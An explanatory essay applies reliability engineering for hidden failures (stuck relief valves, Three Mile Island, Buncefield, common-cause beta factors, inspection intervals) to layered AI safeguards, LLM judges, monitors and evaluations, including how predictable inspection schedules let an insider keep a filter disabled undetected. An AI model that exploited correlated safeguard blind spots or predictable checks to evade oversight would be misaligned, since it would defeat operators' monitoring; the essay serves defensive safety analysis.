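*The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves* (Bukowski, Goble and colleagues, 2014) looks more closely at a vulnerable group of small, low-pressure valves with stainless steel seats. Out of 195 tests, 13 found a valve stuck shut, a rate of one failure per 57 years of service. The site's engineers investigated each case, and Bukowski and colleagues attribute six failures to causes outside the owner's control and seven to the owner, including four valves left in service 11 to 15 months past their test dates. Counting only the first six would halve the failure rate, so they warn owners against relying on idealised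 rates. However, 13 failures at one site are weak evidence for the exact size of the reduction.

In two of the 13 cases, the steel surfaces of the seat and disc had stuck together. Each valve needed about 1.5 times its set pressure to open the first time, then opened close to its setting on the next three lifts. The first lift had revealed the defect but also removed it, so a second test the same day would have found nothing. Repeating a test can therefore be useless even for a defect that the test can detect. A technician who works a valve loose before the official test may also erase the evidence that it had been stuck.

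Another valve passed its test when new in 2001. It stuck in 2004, at 2.4 times its set pressure, and again in 2007, at 3.2 times. After the 2007 test it opened normally three times and qualified to return to service without further examination. The staff took it apart anyway because of its history, and while rebuilding it they found that the manufacturer had fitted the wrong spring. Two pressure tests had revealed the sticking but not its cause, which had been present for at least six years.

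A valve that passes a test before installation may give protection only briefly. Bukowski, Gross and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions in Stainless Steel Trim*, examined 481 tests of new valves. In 233 of them the steel surfaces showed signs of sticking, and four valves arrived stuck shut. All four were among the 251 with wider seats (1.6 per cent of that group, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3 per cent). The test frees a stuck valve, but its surfaces may stick again in service, and nobody knows how quickly. If this takes only weeks, about 1.6 per cent of wider-seat valves that passed before installation give no protection for most of the years until their next test.

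### Two accidents

On 28 March 1979, the main supply of water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps were running, but two valves that should have been open were shut, so no water got through. The operators assumed it was flowing. After eight minutes, one of them noticed the closed valves and opened them, according to Atomic Insights' *Sabotage may have started Three Mile Island accident*, a blog post that argues that somebody had shut them deliberately. The more usual explanation is that they had stayed shut since a test of the emergency system two days earlier. If so, the inspection caused the defect, and the accident came before another inspection could find it. The control room displayed the valves' positions, but operators later testified that a tag on the panel had hidden one of the indicator lights, and there was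 no systematic check of the valves when shifts changed.

The defect at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, lasted longer and was harder to find. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a joint report by HSE and the Environment Agency, describes a petrol tank with two defences against overfilling. Supervisors watched a gauge, and an independent switch was meant to shut off the supply if the fuel rose too high. The tank got a new switch on 1 July 2004. A technician tested it by raising a lever, which set off the alarm as a high fuel level would. The lever then had to be returned to horizontal and padlocked there, because the switch could not work if the lever dropped any lower. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position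 or free to fall into it.

The weakness was therefore present from installation, although the report does not record when the lever last dropped. The periodic tests could not reveal it, because testing the switch meant raising the lever out of the disabled position. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warns that such a switch can appear to function normally when tested yet be inoperative in service. If the lever is left down after a third of tests, the switch is out of action for about a third of the time but still passes every test. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, notes that the operating staff disagreed with the maintenance tests and did not believe that the switch worked.

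The defect came to light only when the switch was needed, 17 months after installation. At 3.05 a.m. on 11 December 2005 the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and soon after 6 a.m. the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors could see this fault and often cleared it by raising the gauge and letting it settle again. Nobody established the cause, so the tank kept depending on a switch that the tests could not show to be working.

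The investigation also found that nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button on the control-room screen, which was meant to close the valves beside the tanks. Several supervisors did not know it was unconnected, and the contractor had never tested it. Independent auditors of the site's safety management had concentrated on whether systems were in place and had not checked whether staff used them or whether they worked.

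## Several checks in parallel and defects they share

A plant can guard against a relief valve sticking by fitting two, either of which can relieve the pressure. Similarly, an operator can send every request through two filters and block any that either one flags. Harmful requests then get through only while both filters are down. A single filter is down about 6 per cent of the time. Even if the filters fail independently, both are down for more than the roughly 0.4 per cent of the time that multiplying 6 per cent by 6 per cent gives. The true figure can be far higher if some defects disable both.

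Here, repairs are instant, and both filters have the same failure rate and quarterly inspections as the running example, so λτ is 0.125. The formulas use the short-interval approximation, which gives 6.25 per cent for a single filter and makes the figures for a pair about a tenth too high.

### Why multiplying the averages fails

Suppose the operator inspects both filters on the same day. At time t after the inspection, each is down with a probability of about λt, so both are down with a probability of λ²t². The average over the interval is

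(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ²t² dt = (λτ)²/3.

Multiplying the two separate averages gives (λτ/2)², or (λτ)²/4. For the filters, the correct formula gives 0.52 per cent and the product gives 0.39.

Multiplying the two filters' average chances of being down gives too low a result because both are most likely to be down at the same time of the quarter. The chance that both are down is close to zero just after an inspection and 1.6 per cent just before the next. About 70 per cent of the joint downtime falls in the last month of the quarter. A single filter's average does not show this timing. Multiplying the averages would be correct if the filters' inspection dates had no fixed relation to each other.

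The error grows with the number of checks. For n identical checks inspected together, Lundteigen and Rausand give (λτ)ⁿ/(n + 1), whereas multiplying the separate averages gives (λτ/2)ⁿ. With three filters, the correct figure is (λτ)³/4, or 0.049 per cent, and the product is half that, (λτ)³/8, or 0.024 per cent. If the checks have different intervals, the average has to cover one full cycle of the inspection pattern. MathPages' *Reliability with Periodic Repairs* works through three components inspected every 100, 300 and 1,200 hours. All three are down together for about 5.4 ten-millionths of the time, roughly a fifth more than the product of their averages.

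These formulas apply only if one working check is enough. If the system blocked a request only when both filters flagged it, perhaps to reduce false alarms, a defect in either would let harmful requests through. U would then be about λτ, or 12.5 per cent, twice the figure for a single filter. Requiring two of three filters to flag a request gives a U of (λτ)², or 1.6 per cent.

A second check also means more broken equipment. In *Abridged Petri Nets*, Volovoi (2018) simulated two components with hidden failures, inspected on the same dates and repaired by a single crew. At least one component worked 98.1 per cent of the time, but both worked at once only 73.9 per cent of the time.

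### Inspecting the two filters on different dates

The operator can reduce the joint downtime without any extra tests by inspecting the second filter halfway between inspections of the first. During the half-quarter after the first filter's inspection, the first filter has gone untested for a time t and the second for t + τ/2. The average chance that both are down is

(2/τ) ∫₀^(τ/2) λ²t(t + τ/2) dt = 5(λτ)²/24.

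In the other half-quarter the filters swap places, so the average is the same, 0.33 per cent, compared with 0.52 when both are inspected on the same day. The peak halves, from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, because one filter has always been inspected within the past half-quarter. For three checks with evenly spaced inspections, the unavailability falls to a third, according to Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013) in *IEC 61508*, a paper on test schedules under that standard.

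This advantage depends on how thorough the tests are. In one of the paper's examples, staggering reduces a pair's unavailability by 38 per cent if the tests can find every defect, 16 per cent if they can find nine in ten, and 5 per cent if they can find seven in ten. Defects that the tests can't find accumulate in both components no matter when each is tested.

### Defects that hit both filters

So far the two filters have failed independently. A common cause, such as a faulty update that goes to both, disables them together. The beta-factor model represents this with one extra number, β, the share of a check's defects that also hit the others. Shared defects then arise at the rate βλ, and Lundteigen and Rausand treat them as a single virtual component that the whole system depends on. For two filters inspected on the same day,

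U ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

With β at 0.1, the second term is 0.63 per cent. Sharing one defect in ten therefore adds more downtime than the 0.52 per cent that two fully independent filters would have in total.

| Arrangement | From separate defects | From shared defects | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 6.25% | – | 6.25% |
| Two, same day, β = 0 | 0.52% | 0 | 0.52% |
| Two, staggered, β = 0 | 0.33% | 0 | 0.33% |
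| Two, same day, β = 0.1 | 0.42% | 0.63% | 1.05% |
| Two, staggered, β = 0.1 | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.58% |
| Three, same day, β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 0.66% |

(Rounding explains the small differences in the totals.)

In the fourth row, shared defects and coinciding separate defects each disable the pair about once in 20 years, but the outages from shared defects last longer. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that when a shock disables both filters at once, they have been down for τ/2 on average by the time a test reveals it. For the filters, that is about 46 days. Two separate defects disable the pair only from the time the later one occurs, which is about 30 days on average before the test.

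Shared defects matter even more for reliable equipment. Contini and colleagues consider a pair of components that each fail five times per million hours and are tested every six months. A β of 10 per cent raises their joint unavailability almost eightfold, from 0.016 to 0.12 per cent. The same β only doubles the joint unavailability of the filters. Better components or more frequent tests lower λτ, which reduces the unavailability from separate failures in proportion to the square of λτ, but the unavailability from shared defects only in proportion to λτ itself.

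Staggering also helps with shared defects, because a test of either filter can expose them. It halves their contribution in the table. *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, describes testing the remaining channels as soon as one test finds a fault. According to the guidance, this divides the common-cause effect by the number of channels. An operator who repaired only the first filter would be relying on it alone until the second filter's next inspection.

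### Another copy or a different filter

Adding a third copy of the filter lowers U from 1.05 to 0.66 per cent, but more copies cannot bring it below 0.63 per cent. Just two filters with no defects in common would bring U down to 0.52 per cent.

Real filters will rarely be that different, though. Two somewhat different filters would match the three copies only if β fell from 10 per cent to below 3 per cent. The different filter also has to be reasonably reliable. If it shared no defects with the first but broke twice as often, the pair would be down 1.04 per cent of the time, about the same as two copies. So buying a third copy can make sense. A fourth would reduce downtime by only 0.03 percentage points, whereas halving β among three copies would reduce it by 0.3.

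For a pair, shared defects cause more than half of the downtime when β exceeds roughly two-thirds of λτ. This threshold is about 8 per cent with quarterly inspections and 3 per cent with monthly ones. Above it, adding a different kind of filter helps more than adding another copy, provided that the new filter avoids most of the shared defects.

The value of β therefore has to come from experience. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, an account of Norwegian oil and gas research, reports that few people have systematically studied field data on common causes outside the nuclear industry. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived beta factors for the oil and gas industry from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six petroleum facilities. Their values were higher than those in many other data sources.

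### Layered AI safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence may be advisable for general-purpose AI. How much protection they give depends heavily on how independent they are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Even with a β of only 1 per cent, shared failures alone would have a probability of one in a thousand.

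An AI system might have an input filter for requests, an output filter for answers and a monitor that watches what the system does. The clearest common cause is a shared configuration file. If all three safeguards read the same list of exempt accounts, one wrong entry exempts an attacker from all of them. If a fifth of each safeguard's defects are errors in that file, β is at least 0.2.

The effect of a shared base model is less visible, because all three safeguards may be running properly and still misjudge the same request. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that in forecasting, ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Buying models from different companies may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google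 on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system is.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take. The safeguards were fixed text-matching rules and several "judges", language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. Two judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent, about half of each judge's misses, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of 1.1 per cent. The rules missed 13.4 per cent, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent errors.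 The misses of judges from different vendors overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same vendor.

This supports using a different kind of check, but the evidence has limits. Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges' but could not establish that they were independent, and no attacker was adapting to the safeguards. The rules missed 53 per cent of one group of test cases, which fell outside the area they were written for. Adding rules for such cases cut the rules' total misses by a fifth but caught nothing that got past any three of the judges.

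The judges may overlap because they share a flaw or because some actions are hard to judge. Hard cases have the same effect as the last weeks of the quarter. Both checks are weak at once, so the average of the product exceeds the product of the averages. Difficulty explained 32 to 62 per cent of Yang's excess, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around one model and also found that difficulty explained much of the overlap. They could not attribute the rest to particular pairs of safeguards. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the size of an excess also depends on what one counts as independent and on which models and questions one compares.

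A shared test suite can also do harm without causing any defect, by leaving the same kinds of defect in every safeguard it certifies. If the quarterly suite misses a tenth of each filter's defects, and these remain until both filters are overhauled every four years, the pair is down about 2.9 per cent of the time instead of 0.52 per cent, even with β at zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an extreme case where one model writes software, defends it and tests it, so a flaw in its blind spot passes through all three stages. Grading code can also be a common cause, as with an error that reached several AI models.

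None of these studies provides a β for the formula, so Yang's "about half" can't be used as one. The studies measure how often two safeguards miss the same input, whereas β is the share of defects, arising over months or years, that disable both safeguards.

To estimate β, operators would need a log of every defect found in each safeguard, with its cause, its likely start date and the other safeguards it disabled. The log would have to include defects that did no harm because another layer was working. Public incident reports tend to leave these out, so an estimate based on them would be too high. Operators would also have to pool their records, because at the rates assumed here a pair of filters has one shared defect in 20 years. Collecting ten would require observing 100 pairs for two years. Breaking a shared component in a test copy would show which safeguards fail with it, but not how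 often it breaks in practice.

No such log appears to have been published for AI safeguards, and the choice of β makes a large difference. Adding a second filter cuts the downtime to about an eleventh if β is 1 per cent, but only to about half if β is 50 per cent.

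## Choosing the inspection interval

So far the operator has inspected the filter every quarter without giving a reason. An operator could instead calculate the interval from a downtime target, how long each test takes the filter offline, or costs. These methods give 29, 38 and 52 days respectively, all shorter than a quarter. The calculations use the approximation U ≈ λτ/2 and assume, unless stated otherwise, that inspections find every defect.

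### Working back from a target

If the operator wants the filter to be down for no more than a share U of the time, the approximation gives the interval directly:

τ = 2U/λ.

If the target is for the filter to be broken no more than 2 per cent of the time on average, and it breaks once every two years, the inspection interval τ is 0.08 years, or 29 days. The share of time it is broken is proportional to the failure rate, so if the filter really breaks once a year, inspecting it every 29 days leaves it broken 4 per cent of the time.

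The complications described earlier change the inspection interval by very different amounts. Allowing for a one-day repair shortens it to 27 days. If each inspection finds only a random half of the defects, the operator has to inspect every 10 days. Two filters that share no defects could meet the same target with inspections every 179 days, or every 142 days if they share one defect in ten. If the test covers only 90 per cent of defects and the rest are found only at an overhaul every four years, no interval meets the target, because the uncovered defects alone cause 10 per cent downtime.

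### When each test takes the filter offline

Suppose that the operator can't test a copy and has to take the filter offline for a time θ at each inspection, while requests keep arriving. Testing then adds θ/τ to the unavailability:

U ≈ λτ/2 + θ/τ.

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − θ/τ², to zero gives the interval with the least downtime:

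τ = √(2θ/λ).

If a test takes one day, the best interval is 38 days. Hidden defects and testing then each put the check out of action 2.6 per cent of the time, for a total of 5.2 per cent. Quarterly tests would raise the total to 7.3 per cent. Weekly tests would raise it to nearly 15 per cent, almost all of it from testing.

No schedule can therefore reach the 2 per cent target with a one-day test. To reach it, the operator would have to cut the test to three and a half hours and run it every 15 days. Mistakes during tests also raise the total, but they don't change the best interval if the next inspection always corrects them.

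### Balancing inspection costs against downtime

Let c be the cost of an inspection and k the cost of a full year's downtime. The yearly cost is then

c/τ + kλτ/2,

which is lowest at

τ = √(2c/(λk)).

Suppose an inspection costs $20,000. If 1,000 harmful requests arrive each year and each one that gets through does $4,000 of harm on average, k is $4 million. The best interval is then 52 days.

| Interval | Inspections | Downtime | Total a year |
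|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | $283,000 | $71,000 | $354,000 |
| 52 days | $141,000 | $141,000 | $283,000 |
| 91 days | $80,000 | $250,000 | $330,000 |
| 103 days | $71,000 | $283,000 | $354,000 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. In general, an interval x times the best one multiplies the lowest cost by (x + 1/x)/2. Operators rarely know k or λ well, but an estimate of either that is four times too high or too low changes the interval by only a factor of two, and so raises the total cost by 25 per cent. An interval ten times too long, however, multiplies the lowest cost by about five.

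Although the totals are equal, the filter is down 1.8 per cent of the time with a 26-day interval and 7.1 per cent with a 103-day interval. The operator pays for the inspections, but other people may suffer most of the harm from the downtime. If so, an operator that counts only its own losses will choose too long an interval.

The calculation assumes that nobody notices when a harmful request gets through. If the first miss reveals the defect, the misses cost about $2,000 a year, a tenth of the price of one inspection.

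If nobody can agree on k, the formula can be used in reverse to find the k that an inspection interval implies. An operator who pays $20,000 for each inspection and inspects every 29 days is acting as if a year's downtime cost $12.5 million. Inspecting quarterly at the same price implies about $1.3 million.

### The checking problem and its extensions

The cost rule goes back to a problem that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan posed in 1963, in which each check of a unit costs a fixed amount, and so does each day between its failure and the discovery. With a constant failure rate the checks should be evenly spaced, at the interval that solves

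e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ = λc/k.

For the filter the solution is 51 days. For short intervals the left side is close to (λτ)²/2, which gives the square-root rule.

If the unit wears out, the intervals should shrink as it ages. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, give an example with an average life of 200 time units. The best schedule has the first check after 123 units and the next three after gaps of 77, 70 and 67. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's procedure finds such schedules by trial and error, so later authors proposed simpler methods. Kaio and Osaki compared the schedules from three of these methods with the optimum. The time of the first check ranged from 114 to 131 units, but the expected cost was never more than half a per cent above the minimum.

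One of the simpler methods builds on Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, which replaces the separate dates with a checking rate that varies smoothly over time. If r(t) is the failure rate at age t, the best checking rate is √(k r(t)/(2c)). An operator should therefore check twice as often when the failure rate is four times as high, as it might be in the weeks after a major update. Keller also gives a schedule that limits the worst case when the failure probabilities are unknown.

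Missed defects shorten the best interval if the misses are random. For a detection probability p, the mean hidden time is about τ(1/p − 1/2), so the best interval becomes

τ = √(2pc/((2 − p)λk)).

When p is 0.5, the filter's best interval falls from 52 days to 30. Low coverage lengthens the interval slightly. If the test can find only 90 per cent of defects, the best interval is 54 days, because each inspection has fewer defects to find. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss failures, with any distribution of lifetimes.

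Defects that the routine test doesn't cover need their own inspection interval. Vaurio (1999), in *Availability and cost functions for periodically inspected preventively maintained units*, chooses two intervals together, one for inspections and one for replacements. For a rough estimate of the filter's full-check interval, suppose that a full check costs $200,000 and that a tenth of the defects can be found only by a full check. The square-root rule then gives 17 months, so the four-yearly overhaul would be much too infrequent.

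### How aviation limits hidden failures

Aviation regulators limit the chance that a hidden failure is present, which avoids putting a price on a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls hidden defects "latent failures". Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, requires manufacturers to eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical, and otherwise to minimise the time it can persist. A latent failure is significant if it could combine with other failures or events to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

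When two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding further fault tolerance is impractical. For any failure that would complete such a pair, the probabilities of the hidden failures it could combine with must also total no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this would cover even failures that do harm only in combination with several others. The FAA dropped the wider requirement, which also brought its rule closer to the European one. It moved the figure into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

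That guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, multiplies the failure rate by the exposure time, which is how long a failure could stay hidden. The product, λτ, is the height of the sawtooth just before an inspection. The average unavailability is half that height, so the limit corresponds to an average of about 0.05 per cent. To meet it, the operator of the filter would have to inspect every 17.5 hours, or 500 times a year. With quarterly inspections, the filter would meet the limit only if it developed a defect no more than once every 250 years on average.

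How long a failure may stay hidden also depends on how often the other part fails. In the guidance's example, the second failure occurs once per million flight hours. With a 1-in-1,000 chance that the first failure is already present, the result is one catastrophe per billion flight hours, which is the overall limit. If the second part fails ten times as often, the chance of a hidden failure must be ten times smaller. The calculation is the same as δ × U for the filter, with the second failure as the demand.

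The guidance calls periodic checks "undesirable" where reliable monitoring is practical. Where it isn't, the guidance favors checks that the pilots start or the system runs at power-up over maintenance checks at long intervals. It also allows exceptions to the 1-in-1,000 figure. Frequent invasive work beside the runway could introduce errors, so doing the work less often in a proper workshop may be safer.

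### An AI agent whose behaviour drifts

Unlike the filter, which either works or doesn't, an AI agent can get better or worse by degrees. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October 2026, Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. They analysed 2,611 interviews recorded from March to August, which reviewers had scored in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight, on nine aspects such as delays and the structure of the conversation.

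A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. The raw average therefore stayed flat, while the adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is consistent with the rise in the adjusted score.

To find out how long an evaluation stays useful, Zhang and Esposito model reliability as a quantity that wanders at random. Its variance grows by q each week, and so does the firm's uncertainty about the agent. If κ is the weekly cost of one unit of that variance and c the cost of a batch, the cheapest number of weeks between batches is

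h = √(2c/(κq)),

provided that sampling error within a batch is small. This is the filter's cost rule, with q in place of λ and κ in place of k.

They could estimate q, but they lacked κ and the full cost of a batch, so they could not compute the best interval. They report that the reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month over six months, or about $3,300 for each of the 14 batches. That figure also covers scoring 910 recordings from before release, and it leaves out engineers' time. At $3,300 a batch, the fortnightly schedule would be about right if misjudging the agent by 0.2 standard deviations cost the firm roughly $9,000 a week, but nobody has measured that weekly cost.

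Zhang and Esposito calculate a horizon rather than a best interval. The agent's score changed by 0.20 standard deviations around its largest software release, in April. If the firm stopped evaluating the agent and released nothing new, its uncertainty about the score would reach that size after about five weeks. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 14 batches, and its 95 per cent range is 1 to 21 weeks.

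The agent's score moved in a few steps rather than drifting gradually. The steps came around the April release, in late May, and around two releases in late July. Nothing in the change log explains the May step, and without it the remaining movement between releases is consistent with no drift. The engineers may have made a change without logging it, the supplier may have updated the underlying model under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. The five-week figure is therefore better read as a warning to firms that rely on their change logs than as the age at which an evaluation expires.

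The step in May was also an improvement, so q is not a failure rate. Serious failures followed a different course, rising from 2.8 per cent of interviews in March to 6.3 per cent in early May, then falling to 2.5 per cent in August. After a quarter without evaluation, the firm could not have known whether its serious failure rate was at the top or the bottom of that range.

The paper also shows that an evaluation is useful only if someone acts on it. The firm got new scores about every two weeks but released changes to the agent only three times in five months. If fixes can go out only on scheduled release dates, inspecting more often between releases doesn't get defects fixed sooner. Only the last inspection before each release matters, unless the operator is willing to switch the system off in the meantime.

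### Inspecting after a change or a repair

If defects tend to occur when something is changed, the operator can inspect after each change instead of on fixed dates. Suppose the operator changes the filter once a month. Monthly inspections on unrelated dates give a U of 2.1 per cent. If 80 per cent of defects occur during a change, inspecting straight after each one reduces U to 0.4 per cent with the same number of tests.

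Inspecting only after changes works best when the changes are evenly spaced. If they happen at random times, some gaps are long, and defects that don't come with a change stay hidden for twice as long on average. Inspecting only after changes is then better than inspecting at regular intervals only if more than half of all defects come with a change.

Tying inspections to a change log also depends on the log being complete. A schedule tied to micro1's log would have missed the step in late May. Zhang and Esposito suggest routinely running an evaluation after each release and basing the regular interval on the movement that the log doesn't explain.

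A repair can also prompt an inspection. Liu and Rausand, in *Proof testing of safety-instrumented systems*, consider a shutdown system in which some faults set off an alarm and others stay hidden. When technicians come to fix a revealed failure, they can test for hidden defects as well. If revealed failures occur at a rate ρ, the paper approximates the unavailability from hidden defects as

U ≈ λτ/(2 + ρτ).

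In the paper's simulations of a system tested once a year, with 1.75 revealed failures a year, the extra tests cut U from 0.87 to 0.46 per cent. The lower figure seems somewhat optimistic. If the yearly tests stay on schedule and the extra ones happen at random times, a hidden defect lasts 3.6 months on average, which gives a U of 0.53 per cent.

Liu and Rausand also find that it hardly matters whether the extra test postpones the next scheduled one. This is nearly true when revealed failures are rare. But if the filter had four revealed failures a year, a direct calculation gives 4.6 per cent when the quarterly inspections stay on schedule and 5.2 per cent when each extra test moves the next inspection to three months after that test. Postponing inspections in this way saves about two a year.

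Signs of trouble are less reliable triggers for inspection than logged changes. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations of a small statistical model whose data changed over time. Some retrained the model on fixed dates, others when its errors rose or a statistical test detected a change. If the model did not learn between retrainings, fixed dates gave 9 to 16 percentage points more accuracy after a sudden or gradual change. When conditions switched back and forth, retraining on rising errors did 4 points better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

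The error trigger did badly because it often reacted to noise, using up about two-thirds or more of its allowed retrainings before the real change came. Retraining is only loosely comparable to inspection, which examines a model without changing it. The simulated operator also learned of every error immediately. A hidden defect gives no such signal, so an operator who waits for signs of trouble may wait indefinitely.

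### Inspections that someone can predict

An accidental defect stays in place until an inspection finds it, but someone who causes a defect deliberately may be able to hide it from inspectors. For example, an insider who switches the filter off for a friend and knows the inspection dates can switch it back on the evening before each inspection and off again the day after. The filter then passes every test even though it is off nearly all the time. A shorter interval helps little as long as he knows the dates.

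Inspecting at completely random times removes that safety, because an inspection is equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was. But it also doubles the average wait between a defect and the next inspection, from τ/2 to τ, because a defect is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With four inspections a year on average, the filter's U for accidental defects rises from 6 to 11 per cent.

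A compromise is to hold one inspection at a random moment in each quarter. The gap between successive inspections then varies from almost nothing to almost two quarters, with a mean of τ and a variance of τ²/6. The mean hidden time is the average squared gap divided by twice the average gap:

(τ² + τ²/6)/(2τ) = 7τ/12.

| Timing | Mean hidden time of an accidental defect | Time in which an insider is safe |
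|---|---|---|
| Fixed date each quarter | τ/2 (46 days) | nearly the whole quarter |
| Random moment in each quarter | 7τ/12 (53 days) | from the inspection to the end of the quarter |
| Wholly random | τ (91 days) | none |

With the costs assumed earlier, and the average interval adjusted to suit, the compromise costs 8 per cent more than fixed dates, and wholly random timing costs 41 per cent more. But under the compromise, an insider who notices the inspection knows that he is safe until the quarter ends, which is half of the time on average.

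Such problems belong to the theory of inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. *Imperfect Inspection Games* presents the problem as an extension of failure detection in reliability theory. In failure detection, the inspector usually knows how failures are distributed in time and only has to find the cheapest schedule, whereas in a game the other side chooses when to commit the violation and can take the schedule into account.

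Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two quarters, and an insider wants to disable the filter in one of them. The insider gains 1 if he gets away with it, loses 1 if the inspector catches him, and gets 0 if he leaves the filter alone. If the inspector always inspects in the same quarter, the insider will disable the filter in the other.

The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first quarter with probability one-third and otherwise wait for the second. An insider who acts at once gains 1 with probability two-thirds and loses 1 with probability one-third, an average gain of one-third. If the insider waits, then with probability one-third the inspector has already used the inspection, and the insider can act freely and gain 1. Otherwise the insider does not act and gets nothing. Waiting therefore also gives an average gain of one-third, so neither quarter is better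 for the insider. The inspector favours the second quarter because an early inspection leaves the rest of the period unguarded.

Penalties also reduce the insider's average gain, from one-third to one-tenth if he loses eight times as much when caught as he gains when he succeeds.

Bernhard von Stengel, a mathematician at the London School of Economics, has solved a more general version in which the inspector doesn't learn what happened in the periods without an inspection. He finds that an inspector who commits to a random plan in advance can get the other side to obey the rules as long as inspections remain. In the two-quarter example, the inspector could commit to inspecting in the first quarter with a probability slightly above one-third. The insider would then do better to obey the rules in that quarter, but he could still break them without being caught in the second if the inspection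 had already taken place.

With a software filter, the operator may be able to hide that an inspection has happened. If the test requests look like ordinary ones and arrive by the same route, the insider can't tell whether this quarter's inspection is over. The operator could then use the compromise schedule without giving the insider a safe half-quarter.

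## Applying the model to AI safety checks

The formulas treat the request filter like a relief valve, but a filter doesn't corrode, and AI developers inspect more than filters. A downtime figure for an AI system means little until someone has specified which safety check can fail, what counts as a need for that check, and how its defects arise.

### Safeguards, models and evaluations

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates three arguments a developer can make about an AI model: that it can't cause a given harm ("inability"), that it could but won't ("trustworthiness"), or that it could but safeguards prevent it ("control"). A broken filter undermines only the control argument, but a broken evaluation can undermine any of them, because all three usually rely on evaluations.

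| | Safeguard | Model's behaviour | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | The filter passes harmful requests that it should block | The model does harm that it should avoid, or gains a dangerous ability | The test gives a pass whatever the state of the system |
| Demand | A harmful request | A situation in which the model could do the harm | A test of a system that has a defect |
| Inspection | Sending known harmful requests by the public route | A safety evaluation or red-team audit | Running the test on a system with a planted defect |
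| Repair | Correcting or retraining the filter | Retraining the model or restricting its use | Correcting the test and repeating earlier runs |

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, translate the terms similarly. They count a change of software or policy as a repair and measure exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls. A rate per year is convenient for a filter in constant use, but a rate per task may suit an agent that runs only occasionally.

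A defect in the evaluation does harm only when the filter is broken, because it keeps the operator from finding out. Suppose the quarterly test itself breaks once every four years on average, and then passes every filter. The filter's unavailability rises from 6.0 to 7.5 per cent if the operator checks the test once a year by running it on a filter with a planted defect, and to 22 per cent if the operator checks it only every four years. The test record would look better than before, because the broken test would record passes for broken filters.

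An evaluation can also change while still working. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes changes in the service, in how people use it and in how its answers are judged, each of which invalidates a different part of the evidence. At micro1, a stricter reviewer hid an improvement in the interview agent. A more lenient one could hide a decline, so Zhao advises recording versions of the scoring rules and the judge separately from versions of the service.

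### The objection that software doesn't wear out

Functional-safety standards apply failure rates to hardware but not to software. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, defines random hardware failures as unpredictable ones that follow a probability distribution. A systematic fault has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification, and only a change to the design or the process removes it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the standard deals only with systematic faults for software. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) concludes that no method restricted to random failures can give the reliability of software, because software doesn't wear out and all its faults are systematic.

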